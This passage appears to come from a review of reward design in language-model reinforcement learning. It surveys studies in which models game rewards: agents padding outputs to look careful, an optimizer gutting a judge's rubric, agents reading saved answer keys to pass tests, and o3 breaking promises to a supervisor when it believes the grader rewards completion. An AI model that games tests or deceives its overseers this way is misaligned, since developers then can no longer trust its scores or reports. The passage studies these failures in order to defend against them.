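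A longer account concerns program-checked training, in which no AI judge supplied the reward. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (subtitled *What Broke & Why*), describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with a search tool. Leaving out the weights, the reward was

F1 + grounding − search cost − repeated queries − malformed tool calls

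F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the known answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding measures the answer's overlap with the retrieved passages. The last term is a format penalty.

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference answers on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent was making about one search per question, which would have kept the penalties for cost and repetition low. Around step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong output. Verma doubled the length limit, but the collapse recurred.

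Each term paid out whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could earn reward for looking careful. Verma argues that different weights would only have moved the exploit, and changed the form of the reward instead:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (the other four terms)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose a completely wrong answer scores 0.4 for behavior, and another answer has an F1 of 0.3 but scores 0 for behavior. If the two scores are simply added, the wrong answer gets 0.4 and the other gets 0.3. With the multiplier, the wrong answer gets 0 and the other still gets 0.3.

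Verma prefers this soft gate to a hard one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO does not differentiate the reward, so the practical advantage is that partly correct answers still earn some credit for good behavior.

The gate also turns off the penalties, including the one for format, when the agent fails completely. A wrong answer gets 0 whether its tool calls are valid or malformed. In a later chapter on web agents, Verma keeps penalties for invalid calls, unsafe actions and loops outside the gate.

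If almost no answer is correct, the gate stays closed and the model learns nothing from the behavior rewards, much as it learns nothing from a format gate that every answer fails. For such tasks, Verma recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems. The design also needs a trustworthy measure of correctness. If an AI judge's score controlled the gate, an answer that fooled the judge would open the gate and receive the behavior rewards too.

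### How strong Verma's evidence is

Verma removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. Without the gate, training did not collapse, but results were worse. With F1 as the only reward, the agent searched far too often and the run collapsed by about step 600. Tests of the individual behavior terms are incomplete. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory near step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost term at about step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty has no result yet.

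The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved this 7.7-point difference, which is larger than the 6.9-point fall that revealed the hacking. The same agent came first in both evaluations, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

Verma next tried normalizing each of the five terms separately, using a method called Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization. It shares the acronym GDPO and the basic idea with the method of Liu, Dong and colleagues, but Verma warns readers not to confuse the two. None of its four versions beat the gated reward. Verma attributes this to correlation between the terms, since an agent that searches well tends to ground its answers better and to spend more. Normalizing the terms separately can therefore produce conflicting updates,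 and it gives the term for avoiding repeated queries as much influence as the term for correctness.

This is weak evidence against separate normalization in general, because one of the four versions was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory around step 213. Liu and colleagues reported better results with their GDPO method on tool calling, where they had only two reward terms to balance.

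### Rewards that spoil a model

Rewarding format alone is the extreme case of rewarding a behavior unconditionally. In one small program-checked run on school arithmetic, a half-billion-parameter model trained this way went from using the requested answer tags 44% of the time to using them every time, while its accuracy fell from 23% to under 3%. In another run, a reward weighted 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format improved both. These are single runs of a very small model, but the first clearly shows that a policy can satisfy a format check perfectly while getting worse at the task.

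*A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* (Jain, Singhvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that aggressive penalties made a small model excessively negative in early experiments. The model was being trained to score job applications and select or reject each candidate. Its reward came from fixed rules applied to synthetic applications, so this was also program-checked training.

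They give no figures for those runs, but their final reward shows how penalties can have this effect. Selecting a candidate scores 2 if the candidate is qualified and −1 if not, while rejecting one scores −2 if the candidate is qualified and 0 if not. If q is the probability that a candidate is qualified, selecting scores 2q − (1 − q) on average and rejecting scores −2q, so selecting is better whenever q is above 20%. If selecting an unqualified candidate scored −10 instead, q would have to exceed 71%, and an unsure model would do best to reject most candidates.

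Jain and colleagues settled on milder penalties, a very low learning rate, a KL penalty and a single pass through the data. They call this "gentle polishing", and it is unclear which part of it helped. Accuracy on 104 test cases rose from 89.4% before reinforcement learning to 91.4% after it, a difference of two cases. The final model selected no unqualified candidates but wrongly rejected about nine of the 61 qualified ones, the kind of error that harsh penalties encourage.

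### Deterministic checks that overrule the judge

Some developers respond to an unreliable judge by taking the final decision away from it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) draws on months of running systems in which one AI model rewrites another's instructions to raise its score. This search for higher scores puts pressure on the evaluation similar to that in reinforcement learning, although the models' parameters do not change.

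In one case, a system was optimizing the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge began writing prose without ratings. When the parser found no rating, the surrounding code silently recorded a 3. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions. The same could happen in RLAIF if a parsing error produced a middling reward instead of failing the answer.

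Another optimizer learned to fill explanations with vocabulary the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but detection of actual defects did not improve. The new text was syntactically valid, so a parser could not catch the problem. In a third case, agents with access to files found saved answer keys and passed all 47 contract tests. Without that access, the same system passed 68.1%.

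Wahi's remedy is a set of fixed checks whose rejections an AI reviewer cannot overturn. The checks limit the number of edits and added examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the revised prompt still parses. Changes that pass go to the AI reviewer. The system then reruns the tests and undoes any change that lowers the pass rate.

Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. Six were for problems in the text of a change, including the placeholder rubric, although Wahi says a person caught that one. Another six were reversals of reviewer-approved changes after the pass rate fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The last involved a test case that no system could pass legitimately, so a perfect score would indicate cheating. Fixed checks were useful, but rerunning the tests caught about as many bad changes as inspecting the text did.

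Wahi also tried to repair the code-rating judge, whose original prompt matched the reference ratings exactly on 46.3% of 54 repositories. Four rounds of rewording and additions to the prompt produced no lasting gain, and agreement stood at 42.6% before Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. That change raised agreement to 51.9%, only three repositories more than the original prompt. An AI model had supplied most of the reference ratings.

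### What large developers report

DeepSeek has varied its rewards with the type of task. For R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its 2025 reasoning model R1, the company used fixed rules to reward accuracy and format. It avoided learned reward models because it had found that they could be hacked in large-scale training. A program could check most of R1-Zero's tasks. By 2026, DeepSeek was using rubrics and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, while keeping rules for the rest.

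Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as well. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing data include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues, which no format check can measure. Shan and Shao note that developers often document these practices only partially.

The electronics company Xiaomi reports a "multi-layer defense against reward hacking" in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). During training, an AI grader also compares solutions to the same task, so those that pass the tests can still receive different rewards for quality and efficiency. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million, and grading used 12.7% of the compute. The model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training, but this increase does not show how much the defenses contributed.

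Tan and colleagues cite the Xiaomi team when introducing their own format gate for missing or malformed files. They describe an agent that saves plain Markdown text under a .docx file name. The file is not a valid Word document, but an AI judge that reads only the text can still give it partial credit. A format gate is well suited to catching this exploit because a program can test the file's validity directly.

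### Sensitivity to what graders reward

Training can also change how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, calls this dependence reward-seeking. Reward-seeking differs from the reward hacking in the bicycle example, which required no beliefs about the judge.

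Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

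The early version broke the promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewards completion, and 24% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both sets of documents made the early version break the promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

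A broader test used 14 coding evaluations and harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average, the model followed the grader's supposed preferences more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When no grader was involved, its responses to users' and developers' preferences changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

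The o3 documents about honesty described a grader for verifiable rewards, so this result does not show that AI judges have the same effect. It does suggest that checks during training may not distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows its developers, because both act the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalizing a model that follows the grader may only teach it what earns reward in that setting. By the same reasoning, a model might follow a required format only when it expects a check.
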